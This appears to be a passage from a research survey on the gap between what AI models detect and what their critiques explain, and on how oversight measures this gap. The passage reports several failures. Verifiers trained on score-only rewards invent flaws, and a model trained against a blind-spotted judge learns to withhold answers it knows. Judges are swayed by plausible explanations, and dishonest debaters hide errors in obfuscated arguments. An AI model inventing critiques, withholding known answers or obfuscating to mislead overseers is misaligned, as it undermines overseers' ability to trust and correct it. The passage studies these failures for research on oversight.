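Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how far a plausible text can sway a judge. They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures in which models tend to report things that aren't there. In the main set, 96 proposed answers were wrong and 84 were right. The answers stayed the same throughout, and only the text that came with them changed:

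- In the baseline, the judge saw no explanation.
- A plain justification gave ordinary reasons for the answer.
- A chain of thought was the step-by-step reasoning that a model had written along with the answer.
- A persuasive argument used one of 41 rhetorical techniques, such as threats.
- Two controls used either vacuous text with nothing specific to the question, or an explanation from a different question.

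Judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation. This fell to 29.7% with a plain justification, 28.6% with a chain of thought and 29.9% with a persuasive argument, so deliberate persuasion worked no better than ordinary reasons. Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text was vacuous.

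The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 23.3% without an explanation and about 12% with one. The two changes nearly cancel out in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points. Cai and colleagues separated them with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

CRR is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, IRR is the share of right answers that it rejects, and z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it is more willing to accept any answer. With the average rates, a plain justification moves c from about −0.46 to −0.84 but d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues also found a clear shift in c and no clear change in d′ when they worked judge by judge, so the explanations made the judges more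 lenient without making them noticeably better or worse at telling answers apart.

The controls suggest that specific support for the answer causes the leniency. Vacuous text made judges slightly stricter, and explanations from other questions made them much stricter. With explanations, the open-source judges rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often than without, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them more often. Telling judges to decide conservatively raised rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

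The plausible explanations in the experiment all supported the answer, whereas a critique attacks it, so the results don't show how judges react to false critiques. If false critiques had an equally strong effect in the opposite direction, the judges' rejection rate would rise by about 13 points for wrong answers and about 11 points for right ones. A study that used only flawed answers would then make the critiques look helpful. The judges were also models, and people might respond differently.

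False critiques sometimes succeed. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem. A reviewer model objected that 17 sets of three points need not form 17 distinct circles, and cited a well-known theorem about triangles in support. The first model then changed its answer to 7.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier that could invent its reasons

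Training can encourage false critiques even when there is no rater to persuade. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem arose at DeepSeek during the training of a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarizes any issues it finds, and scores the proof. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap.

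For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. The verifier then trained by reinforcement learning on this reward:

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response includes a summary of issues and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the issues are real. For example, the proof about circles in the first section has a fatal gap because it never establishes that a shortest curve exists. A verifier that scores this proof 0 gets the full reward whether it points out the gap or invents an algebra mistake. A verifier that gives every proof 0.5 always earns at least half the maximum reward.

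The problem is worse when there are only two possible verdicts, since random guessing is then right half the time. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that critiques with faulty steps and correct verdicts often get the same reward as sound ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models give flawed critiques when they correctly pick the better of two responses. The critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. In one example, a model rightly preferred the first of two accounts of the French Revolution. It praised that account's better structure and called both accounts factually correct, but a human reviewer had found historical errors in the second.

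Shao and colleagues' remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the issues in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. They built it into the training in four steps:

1. They trained an initial verifier with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians read its analyses and scored the quality of each as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. They trained the meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to critique these analyses and predict the experts' quality scores.
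4. They continued training the verifier with the meta-verifier's score as a third factor in the reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Under the published rubric, an analysis gets an R_meta of 0 if all the issues it reports are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the issues are valid or if it reports none, but this drops to 0.5 if the analysis contains inaccurate statements or its score doesn't match its findings. The rewards for a proof that the experts scored 0 are as follows.

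| Verifier's analysis | Reward without meta-verifier | R_meta | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal error, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the fatal error and an invented one, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports no issues, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only invented issues, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no issues, scores 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Inventing issues now earns less reward than giving no reasons. Because the factors are multiplied, a good explanation can't make up for a completely wrong score. But under the rubric, the meta-verifier must ignore anything the analysis missed, even obvious errors. If a proof has two fatal errors, naming one is enough for the full reward.

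On held-out proofs, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores were as accurate as before. Better analyses with equally accurate scores are what we should see if the gap has really closed. However, the meta-verifier gave the quality ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may reflect what this particular meta-verifier accepts. The 0.96 also doesn't mean that the verifier identifies 96% of the flaws, because missed flaws don't lower the quality rating. And a single accuracy figure for the proof scores could hide the verifier getting better on flawed proofs and worse on sound ones.

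The same method helped with self-critique. When the model that wrote the proofs had to assess its own work in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta),

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_score and R_meta now apply to the self-assessment. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and accurately explains the flaw earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is correct, it earns nothing. After training, when the system failed to solve a contest problem fully, it typically identified the genuine issues in its proof. Shao and colleagues give no count, but mathematicians did assess these proofs, so this evidence depends less on the meta-verifier than the 0.96 does.

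### Comparing critiques with errors that experts have marked

If experts have recorded where an answer goes wrong, an evaluator can check whether a critique names that error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) provides five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. The science set uses graduate-level questions from the GPQA benchmark. A model drafted a misleading solution to each question, and specialists, most of them with PhDs, revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler. They also recorded which step contained the first error.

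Recchia and colleagues asked models to judge each solution as correct or flawed and to identify any error. Another model then compared the identified error with the expert's record. The table combines their results for the 191 science questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions with the first error identified | Sound solutions rejected |
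|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8 | 53.4 | 62.3 |
| o3-mini | 95.8 | 61.8 | 44.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 65.4 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 41.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 31.4 | 45.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, both old models now, rejected nearly all of the flawed solutions (first column). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rejected 62% of the sound ones, so much of its apparent skill at detection came from rejecting most of what it read. It named the right error in only about half of the flawed solutions.

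The middle column somewhat understates what the models could explain. Even a model given both the correct and the flawed solution agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time, so some of the mismatches must come from ambiguity about where a solution first goes wrong.

In the programming set, correct verdicts often came with bad reasons. For each of 648 programs, GPT-4 wrote an argument that reached the right conclusion about whether the program worked. Human programmers found problems in 323 of these arguments. That rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers sometimes told GPT-4 which side to argue.

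### Whether the checker shares the critic's blind spots

An obvious concern about meta-verification is that the checker is also a language model. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a single model ends up as both verifier and meta-verifier, so it may approve its own false objections. Using models from several companies may not solve this. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used language models to judge short factual answers and found that judges from four labs tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

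Yue and Vance then showed that training against a judge with such a blind spot can teach a model to withhold answers it knows. They rewarded a small Llama model for answers that a judge accepted, and gave it half the reward for "I don't know". The judge wrongly rejected eleven of the model's twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including ones that never appeared in training. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. Using a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss. The loss did not show up in the model's accuracy or its overall rate of refusal.

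These results come from small models answering factual questions, but a similar failure in critique training would directly affect the gap. If a meta-verifier wrongly rejected most complaints that a proof assumes something exists without proving it, the verifier could stop making them while still detecting the flaw. The gap would then widen for this kind of flaw, even as the average quality of critiques rose.

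One reply, made by Shao and colleagues, is that checking a stated issue is easier than finding one, and that models need less training data to learn it. This is plausible for crudely invented issues, since a meta-verifier can reread step 2 and see that it contains no algebra mistake, but less convincing for subtle ones. When Recchia and colleagues asked models to find what was wrong with arguments that reached the right verdict about a program, the best model matched the human annotation only 24% of the time. But the human baseline was only 26%, so the low scores may partly mean that people disagree about what counts as the problem.

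The checker doesn't have to rely on its own judgement. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on experts' scores, and Kong and colleagues gave theirs experts' notes on each proof. Wang and colleagues tested how much such a reference helps on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly on its own and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%.

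Human critiques can also reveal omissions, which DeepSeek's rubric ignores. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, a checker learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. An incorrect point costs more than a missing one. But an invented complaint that has nothing to do with any key point doesn't enter the formula, so this score alone wouldn't stop a critic from padding its list.

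Some critiques can take a form that needs less judgement to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a verifier for images, compares written explanations with boxes drawn around the faulty region. It reports substantially better results from boxes when training also keeps the rewards separate. If people have already marked the faulty region, a program can measure how much the box overlaps it, without asking another model whether the critique sounds right.

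The protection that expert labels give depends on how long the experts stay involved. In the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, the researchers replaced human labelling with an automated process. The verifier analysed each proof many times, the meta-verifier voted on every issue the verifier reported, and the result became the label for further training. Shao and colleagues say that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks. But if the verifier and meta-verifier both missed the same kind of flaw, the new labels would miss it too, and average agreement could remain high if only that kind were affected. To detect this, experts would have to check new proofs and compare their judgements with the automated labels separately for each kind of flaw.

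## Persistent gaps produced by the measurement

Poor measurement can make an open gap look closed or make a gap look impossible to close. A gap may survive better prompts, more samples and more training because the detector scores well without identifying any flaw, or because graders reject correct critiques. In either case, more elicitation won't close the gap, because there is no unstated flaw to bring out. A persistent gap is therefore not enough to show that the model has identified flaws that its critiques leave out.

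### Detectors that respond to irrelevant cues

A detector only has to score flawed answers higher than sound ones, and anything that tends to accompany flaws will help it do so. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their summary detector may have recognized labelers by their writing style and learned that some write flawed summaries more often than others. Such a detector could flag the summary of the quiet king's story without detecting that it leaves out Minecraft. Its only honest critique would be that the style resembles that of a labeler who often writes flawed summaries, which nobody can check against the story.

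This conjecture needs one more assumption to explain the measured gap. A model, not the labelers, wrote the answers used in the measurement. The cue could have worked only if that model had learned to imitate different labelers in different samples, including their typical mistakes. That is possible for a model trained on the labelers' summaries.

Planting a flaw can introduce other cues, since an edited line of code may not match the style of the lines around it. McAleese and colleagues trained detectors of several sizes partly to check for this. Small models should have learned to detect any obvious trace left by the contractors' inserted bugs, but they were poor at distinguishing altered code from unaltered code. This rules out trivial cues, though not subtle ones that only a large model would detect.

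### Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing where

Even a relevant cue may not indicate where the flaw is. An accountant whose columns don't balance can be certain there is a mistake before finding the wrong entry. Similarly, a model that has memorized the right answer to a physics problem can detect that a long derivation ending in a different answer is flawed without locating the error.

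Many small doubts can have the same effect. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gives each an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the model should flag the solution with confidence. But if it has to name one wrong step, any step it names has an 80% chance of being sound. This might explain part of the positive gap on 3-SAT, where the critic had to name a clause that fails while the detector could combine weak evidence from all the clauses.

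*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model has strong evidence that an answer is wrong but little evidence about where the error is. Eight language models checked 237 solutions to difficult physics problems. Three frontier models had written the solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers planted no errors in them. Each checker decided whether a solution contained an error and, if so, which step was the first false one. The checkers did this with only the problem and the solution, and again with the correct final answer as well. The table shows the results, as percentages, for the 107 solutions that contained an error.

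| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the error | 38.3 | 16.5 |
| Flagged a step before the first error | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Flagged the first error | 26.1 | 37.9 |
| Flagged a step after the first error | 20.9 | 34.7 |

When the checkers were given the correct answer, the share of flawed solutions they flagged rose by about 22 percentage points, but the share in which they located the first error rose by only about 12. The gap between detecting and locating errors therefore widened by about 10 points, even though the answer gave the checkers no knowledge of a particular step that they then failed to report. The rise in late flags would make sense if the checkers worked backwards from the conclusion, but Yeadon and colleagues note that their design doesn't establish this.

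The effect was confined to solutions with a wrong final answer, where detection rose by 30 points on average. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning, detection changed by −8 points, with a confidence interval from −20 to +3. A checker that used only the correct answer, flagging every solution whose final answer was wrong, would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (78%) and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and sound solutions, would be 89%, compared with an average of 80% for the eight models given the same answer. But it could not identify any faulty step, so its gap would be 78 points.

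Whether this counts as a gap depends partly on what graders accept. The critique "The final answer should be 12" identifies a real flaw, and an overseer who can confirm the 12 may need nothing more. In the 2022 addition task, a critique was complete if it gave a wrong digit and its correct value. But if the overseer needs to know which step failed, pressing the model to identify the step may only lead it to invent an error. When Yeadon and colleagues told the checkers that a wrong answer was certified correct, they flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of these additional cases, the checkers blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning.

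### Valid critiques that graders reject

The critique score also contains errors. Suppose the hypothetical model from earlier could explain all 80 of the flaws it detects, but graders wrongly rejected 31% of its critiques. Its critique score would be 55, and graders' mistakes would account for the whole 25-point gap.

It's hard to know how often real graders make this mistake, because someone has to decide which critiques were valid, and people disagree about critiques. Labelers who compared critiques for Saunders and colleagues agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. In another experiment, people who had written deliberately misleading summaries reviewed the critiques that other labelers had written or adopted from a model, and considered only 71% to 73% of them valid. We can't tell from these percentages whether the labelers had accepted false critiques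 or the reviewers had rejected true ones.

Obscure critiques are especially easy to reject. In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that users could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. It was right, since a file in "/safedir_old" would pass. But a grader who didn't think of such a case could easily dismiss the objection as a nitpick.

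Giving graders a description of the known flaw helps less when more than one account of it is reasonable. Yeadon and colleagues obtained labels for the physics solutions from physicists and, separately, from a debate between two language models. Where both named a false step, they named the same one only 51% of the time. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed on whether a solution had an error in 86% of cases, but on the exact step in only 43%. A grader who accepts only the recorded step will therefore reject some critiques that a competent physicist would defend.

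People agree more about verdicts than about locations, so errors in the labels will tend to lower critique scores more than detection scores. Even a model that explained every error it detected could therefore show a positive gap. Yeadon and colleagues separately examined 19 solutions for which both sets of labels and the final adjudication marked the same step. When not given the correct answer, the checkers located the error in 38% of these solutions, compared with 26% overall. Some of the difference may arise because errors that everyone can locate are also easier for a model to locate.

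### Critics that beat their detectors

Human checking can also raise the critique score, because it lets the critic search for an objection that a person will accept. Take two answers to the same question, one flawed and one sound, and a detector that cannot tell them apart. It picks the sound answer half the time. Now let the critic guess at a flaw in each answer, and suppose that its guess about the flawed answer is right with probability p. A careful person always rejects the objection to the sound answer. If the guess about the flawed answer is right, the person accepts it and the sound answer wins. If not, the choice is random. The critic therefore leads to the sound answer with probability

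p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

With p = 0.4, this is 70%, compared with 50% for the detector. Both have the same information about which answer is flawed, so the gap of −20 points comes from the person's check.

This search probably contributed to the negative gaps that Saunders and colleagues found on addition and on RACE, a reading-comprehension task. Their published RACE example has two questions with four options each, and a critique names a wrongly answered question and its correct option. There are only six possible critiques of a set of answers, so when an answer is wrong, a random critique succeeds at least a sixth of the time. The critics also never had to decide whether there was a flaw, because every critique in their format follows a "Yes" to the question of whether the answer has any flaws. Saunders and colleagues expect the search effect to be small for highly capable models, and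 they regard it as a genuine advantage of keeping a person involved.

A model can have a zero or negative gap and still fail to explain some of the flaws it detects. If checking adds 20 points to the critique score and these unexplained flaws subtract 20, the measured gap is zero.

A detector can also fall short of what the model could find. In the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues trained detectors to measure how much of the model's knowledge its critiques had brought out. They used pairs of good and bad code, added a large amount of code from other sources, and tuned the mixture for the best performance. The detectors' scores were still a poor guide to what the critics would catch. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

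Luck may have contributed to the 54%, because CriticGPT often makes several comments on one program and critiques with more claims catch more bugs. But luck can hardly explain most of a rate that high on bugs that contractors had deliberately made subtle. The comparison also involved two separately trained models, the detector and the critic. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a detector does not extract everything the model knows, and they left the gap to future work. This counts against Leike's argument that a trained detector gives a good estimate of the information available to the model. If the detector misses information that the critic uses, detection minus critique does not measure what the model leaves unsaid.

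Misleading context can produce the same pattern within a single model. Yeadon and colleagues found 177 cases in which a checker, working without a reference answer, had identified the exact step where the solution went wrong. When they then told the checkers that the solution's wrong answer was certified correct, the checkers reported no error in 55% of these cases.

### What lies behind a gap of 25 points

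In the first account of the invented model, all 55 flaws it explained were among the 80 it detected. If the detector sometimes misses flaws that the critic catches, the results for the 100 flawed answers might look like this instead.

| | Critique names a real flaw | Critique doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the answer | 47 | 33 | 80 |
| Detector misses the flaw | 8 | 12 | 20 |
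| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The gap is still 80 − 55 = 25 points, but 33 detected flaws now lack an explanation. The critic also found eight flaws that the detector missed, which reduces the gap from 33 to 25. A researcher who looked only at the totals would underestimate the number of unexplained detections by about a quarter.

The gap can also shrink without the critic explaining any more of the detector's detections. If training taught the critic to name the flaw in all 20 answers that the detector misses, the gap would shrink from 25 points to 13. The overseer would be better off, but all 33 unexplained detections would remain.

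The model may be able to explain some of the flaws in the 33 answers it flagged without a valid critique. If every flawed answer had the same 80% chance of a flag and, independently, the same 55% chance of a valid critique, we would expect 44 answers with both and 36 with only a flag, close to the 47 and 33 in the table. In that case, another round of sampling would produce valid critiques for many of the 33 and fail to produce them for many of the 47. Researchers would need to repeat both tests on the same answers to find out which flaws the model consistently detects but consistently fails to explain.

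### When the detector's threshold is wrong

The number of answers a detector flags also depends on its threshold. With a slightly lower threshold, the hypothetical detector might flag 90 of the flawed answers, along with more sound ones. The gap would rise from 25 points to 35 without any change in how well the model can tell flawed answers from sound ones.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case of a misplaced threshold. They gave a model the premises of a logical argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. They used 600 arguments, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas, and presented each once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning. For example, if the premises imply that an application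 builds successfully and a testing system marks a module as tested, the invalid conclusion might swap the application and the module.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, so anyone going by its answers would think that it couldn't detect errors at all. Villuri and colleagues then looked for the verdict at two earlier points:

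- They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, on 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- They computed the output margin, which is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO just before it answers. This needs no training, and it reached an AUC of 0.887.

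The model's own output scores therefore separated valid from invalid conclusions fairly well. But the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and the margin was above zero every time. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations too high. The correction replaces zero with a single fitted number τ:

answer YES if score(YES) − score(NO) > τ.

With τ at about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0% on structures held out from the fit. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4%, mostly by moving the average margin to almost zero. Someone who saw only this gain might have thought that the examples taught the model some logic.

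Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers can be uninformative.

| Regime | Probe | Output margin | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High AUC | High AUC | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margin |
| Concealment | High AUC | Near chance | Access to the model's activations |
| Absence | Low AUC | Low AUC | None, as there is no verdict to recover |

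"Concealment" here doesn't imply intent. Villuri and colleagues also call it misalignment, in the geometric sense that the direction the model uses to choose its answer doesn't line up with the direction that encodes the verdict. A model could be in this regime even if hiding the verdict served none of its goals.

Miscalibration accounted for most of the information lost in the experiments. The concealed part, measured as the probe's advantage over the output margin, was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.010 and 0.008 for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model had a different problem, using neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses, which lowered its score to 84.8%. Applying a fitted threshold to its output margin gave 94.2%.

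They found a case of absence in a task where an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about its final position. The false positions were true endpoints from other problems, so the model couldn't identify a false claim from the claim alone. The smallest model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the AUC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin, so the model had hardly worked out the verdict. Even when a verdict is absent, the model may still be able to produce it. On the logic task, letting the smallest model write out its reasoning raised its accuracy to 90.2%, higher than a new threshold could achieve, perhaps because the extra text let it do more of the computation.

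The ant task was a precaution against misleading cues, and such cues did matter on the logic task. A probe given only the conclusion, without the premises, still reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with them. Invalid conclusions often sound less plausible, especially those that negate a valid one. For conclusions that only swapped who did what, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59, so the probe must have relied mainly on the logic for these. A critic that used only plausibility could have flagged many invalid conclusions without being able to say which premise they conflicted with.

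The study tests only verdicts, on artificial tasks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models weren't asked to explain why a conclusion didn't follow, so we don't know whether those with a corrected threshold could have done so. But a threshold error could easily create a detection–critique gap wherever a critic is free to raise no objection. In Kong and colleagues' proof benchmark, for instance, an empty list of errors counts as a verdict of "valid". A model that was too reluctant to object would return many empty lists, though a probe might show that it could tell good proofs from bad ones. The gap measurement by Saunders and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses detection scores only to rank answers, and the critic must write something about each one.

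### Information that a probe can find but the model may not use

Another difficulty is that a probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's output. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. A program wrote the answers to the earlier steps in the model's place, including one deliberate error, such as a number ten times too large, and the model then continued. The study used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

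Goel and colleagues found that probes distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUC above 0.98 in every case. But the same probes could not predict which corrupted problems the model would get wrong after solving the clean version. Their AUC on that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The models also gave almost no outward sign of the corruption. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 responses.

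The near-chance result does not prove that the models ignored the information. The probe fired on 96% to 100% of the corrupted problems, so its output varied too little to be of much use in predicting the outcome. The models also solved at most 31% of the clean problems, so the corruption could explain few of their failures. In a somewhat more direct test, the models generated a fresh answer to replace the corrupted one. The probe then fired on only 32% to 39% of the problems, but accuracy hardly improved. The corruption the probe detected was apparently not the main reason for the wrong answers.

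It is also uncertain how much the probes' success depends on anything the models worked out. When Goel and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of error and tested them on a fifth, the AUC stayed above 0.91, so the probes had not just learned features specific to each kind. But in one Qwen model, a probe reached an AUC of about 0.91 using only the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or number before the model has processed them. The words and numbers in the problem were evidently enough to detect most of the corruption.

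Information counts as latent knowledge only if the model can use it, but a probe's success shows at most that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the activations that the probe depends on and see whether the model's answers change too. Goel and colleagues leave this test to future work.

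## Persistent gaps where the flaw cannot be put into words

Even after researchers have corrected the detector's threshold, recruited careful graders and sampled many critiques, a model may still flag some answers without ever naming their flaws, perhaps because it can't. Saunders and colleagues expected this on some tasks. They point out that people easily tell cats from dogs but would struggle to explain why a certain cat photo doesn't show a dog. Judgements based on heuristics or statistics may often be correct but hard to justify, and it is unclear whether the gap can close completely even for mathematical proofs. They warn that it could remain large after much effort.

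Calling a flaw inarticulable can mean any of three things, and each has its own remedy:

- The model has no route from the information to its words. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can guess where an object is more often than chance would allow while reporting that they see nothing. The remedy is to create a route, through a different question or through training, or else to read the model's activations directly.
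- The model can state the flaw, but this overseer lacks the concepts or the time to check it. A mathematician sees why it matters that the proof about circles never shows that a shortest curve exists. Someone without the training may take the objection for a quibble. The remedy is a better-informed overseer, more time, or an explanation in smaller steps.
- The judgement adds up many weak cues, so no short statement captures it. This is the problem with the cat photo. The remedy is to measure how reliable the verdicts are, or to teach the overseer to make the same judgement from examples.

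### A verdict made of forty weak cues

Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and a detector relies on 40 independent cues. Each cue is present in 60% of flawed answers and 40% of sound ones. Every cue that is present multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every cue that is absent divides them by 1.5. A typical flawed answer has 24 of the cues and lacks 16, so the odds are

1.5²⁴⁻¹⁶ = 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 to 1,

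and the detector can be 96% confident. A critique that names three of the cues supports odds of only about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Even that is too generous, because a typical sound answer has 16 of the cues, and a critic could pick three of those just as easily. A full list of all 40 would justify the verdict, but the overseer would then be checking a statistical model instead of a flaw.

A judgement of this kind creates a gap only when the overseer can't make the same judgement. If someone captions a cat photo "dog", "this is a cat" is a good critique, because the overseer can look at the photo and see that it is one.

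In that case the overseer could treat the detector like a medical test, and rely on its verdicts to the extent that they have been right on answers with known flaws. Saunders and colleagues ask whether developers should train on the detector's verdicts if detection is better than critique. One of their worries is that developers would have very little insight into how the resulting systems generalize. A detector's good record on past answers is weak evidence that it will be right about new kinds of answers, which a model trained to satisfy it is likely to produce.

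### When the overseer cannot check the explanation

An overseer may be able to confirm a flaw that nobody has seen before. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Human labels could not teach a detector to flag it, since the labelers would call the vulnerable code safe. But a critic might still point it out, because a programmer could confirm it once someone had described it. The overseer is the obstacle only if confirming the flaw takes knowledge or time they lack, or if the model describes it in concepts people don't share.

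Researchers can show the same critiques to different people to test whether the gap comes from the people judging them. Saunders and colleagues discuss a setup in which more knowledgeable people provide the correct verdicts and less knowledgeable people judge answers with a model's help. The two groups can differ in expertise or just in how much time they get. If a critique convinces the experts for good reasons but means nothing to the other group, the model has articulated the flaw, and further elicitation would target the model when the problem is that group's understanding.

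The usual remedy for an explanation that is too long to check is to split it up. In recursive debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Debater A breaks the problem into subproblems and answers each one. Debater B picks an answer to dispute, and the debate continues on that subproblem alone, splitting further until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge then only has to check one small claim instead of the whole argument, but this requires B to know which answer to dispute.

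Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make an argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no fix and thought it might be an important limit on both debate and iterated amplification, a related method that also splits hard tasks into easier ones.

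*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example from Barnes about whether a number is prime. The number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, but A claims that it is prime. A splits the possible divisors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no divisor of the number. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the number has only one divisor between 2 and its square root.

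B can know that the number isn't prime, since fast tests recognize composite numbers without finding their divisors. But B can't feasibly tell which claim is false. If B could always pick the right range out of 1,000, B could divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones and pick again. About 100 rounds would find the divisor, since 1,000¹⁰⁰ is 10³⁰⁰, roughly the number of candidates. Nobody knows a fast way to find divisors of such large numbers on an ordinary computer. A random pick would be right one time in 1,000.

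If the judge sides with A whenever B fails to locate an error, dishonest arguments will win. But if the judge accepts B's word that there is an error somewhere, B can defeat any honest argument that is too long to check.

B can make another critique in the prime number example. If a number n is prime and greater than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. B can ask the judge to do this calculation on a computer, and if n is not prime, the remainder will almost always be something else. The conclusion therefore has a short refutation even though nobody can find the faulty step. Few arguments outside mathematics can be tested this way.

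### Replacing the faulty step with a probability

In prover–estimator debate, B estimates how likely each answer is to be right, instead of having to pick out the wrong one. In the example, B would give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. A could show that an estimate was wrong only by distinguishing the false claim from the true ones, which A can't do either. The 0.1% doubts add up to one expected error, which is enough for B to deny that the number is prime.

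The proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* depends on computational indistinguishability, meaning that no feasible computation can tell two cases apart noticeably better than guessing. If debater A obfuscates again in the next round, when the debate turns to one of the subproblems, B's probability will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of subproblems. With 1,000 subproblems, that is one in a million. Even if B were off by this much on every claim, the errors would total only a thousandth, compared with one expected error in A's argument.

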